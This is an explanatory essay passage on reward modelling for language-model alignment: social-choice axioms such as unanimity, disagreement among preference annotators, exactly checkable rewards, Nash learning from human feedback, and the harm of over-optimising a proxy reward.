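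*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that unanimity can also fail for more flexible formulas, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. Unanimity does hold for weighted sums in an idealised case where the compared responses differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount, though majority consistency can still fail. This unanimity result suggests that choosing comparisons more evenly may help, much as broader data helped Skala satisfy a constraint that its formula does not enforce.

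Another option is to change the fitting method. Ge and colleagues construct a voting rule that satisfies both requirements, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that violates them less often than Bradley–Terry fitting does.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The theorems prove that bad cases exist but not that they are common, and in the example the reversed responses differ by only 0.003 in reward, which would hardly affect training. Large groups of annotators also seldom agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response that is better by all three should not get a lower reward.

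### Reference energies and human labels

Chemists' reference data are not perfect either. Coupled-cluster theory and quantum Monte Carlo, which samples electron positions at random, are two of the most trusted methods, yet they disagree about how strongly some large molecules attract each other. But both estimate the same number, so at least one must be wrong, and a more complete calculation could show which.

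People disagree about preference labels much more often. The researchers who built HH-RLHF, a widely used set of preferences, agreed with its annotators on 63 per cent of pairs, and the participants in Wu's experiment agreed with its labels on 56 per cent, where tossing a coin would give 50. Some of this disagreement comes from careless errors, which more labels can average out, but some comes from people wanting different things, and in those cases there may be no single right label.

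Poor labels can also do damage that pairwise accuracy barely reflects. Wu trained reward models after reversing a random share of the labels. Reversing 10 per cent lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but reversing about 16 per cent for a small model, or 33 per cent for a larger one, halved the average score difference between chosen and rejected responses. Reversing the closest pairs did far more harm than reversing the clearest ones, and people are also least consistent on close pairs.

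### Tasks with a right answer

These doubts do not apply to every reward. If the prompt is 17 × 24, a reward of 1 for 408 and 0 for any other answer is exact, whatever annotators prefer. A reward for a formal proof is also exact if a program can check the proof. Such rewards cannot form cycles, and a disagreement about them means somebody has made a mistake.

Developers must still make sure that the check measures what they want. A program can pass all its tests and still fail on an input they did not cover, and bad reasoning can lead to a correct final answer. A reward for correctness also does not measure which of two correct explanations is clearer.

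Unlike the exact functional, many of these rewards are easy to compute, so developers have little need to approximate them. The closest parallel with DFT is a question with a definite answer that is hard to check, such as whether each step of a long informal proof is sound. A reward model for such steps has an exact target, and an expert can improve its labels by checking more carefully. Developers most need reward models for open-ended chat, where they can be least sure that an exact target exists.

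### A reward as a decision

A developer can also defend a reward without claiming that it estimates anything. On this view, fitting a reward model is a way of deciding how the language model should behave, as an election is a way of choosing a government. The Borda rule tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate, and a company might reasonably want that.

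The decision need not produce a score. For any given group and question, a certain percentage of people prefer one response to another, whether or not any reward function fits these percentages. Nash learning from human feedback, one of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey, uses the percentages directly. Its goal is a policy whose responses people would prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time. If two thirds of people prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a, the solution is to give each response a third of the time.

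Razin and colleagues found that a less accurate reward model sometimes improves a policy faster, so even a developer who believes an exact reward exists may choose to train on a different one.

If we treat the reward as a decision, critics can object that the chosen goal is bad or that the people affected had no say in it, but not that it is inaccurate. A reward model can still misrepresent the goal its developers chose, and optimising the model can still do harm.

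We can recognise the harm from over-optimising a proxy even if there is no unique true reward. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* studies what happens when someone maximises a proxy that leaves out part of what matters. In one example, happiness x and beauty y are both valuable, but limited resources require 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. Starting with 3 of each and maximising happiness alone leads to about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Someone who values the two equally sees the total fall from 6 to 4.25, and someone who counts beauty double sees it fall from 9 to 4.25. They weigh beauty differently but agree that the optimisation went too far. This agreement has limits, since someone who counts happiness triple would see a slight gain, from 12 to about 12.7.
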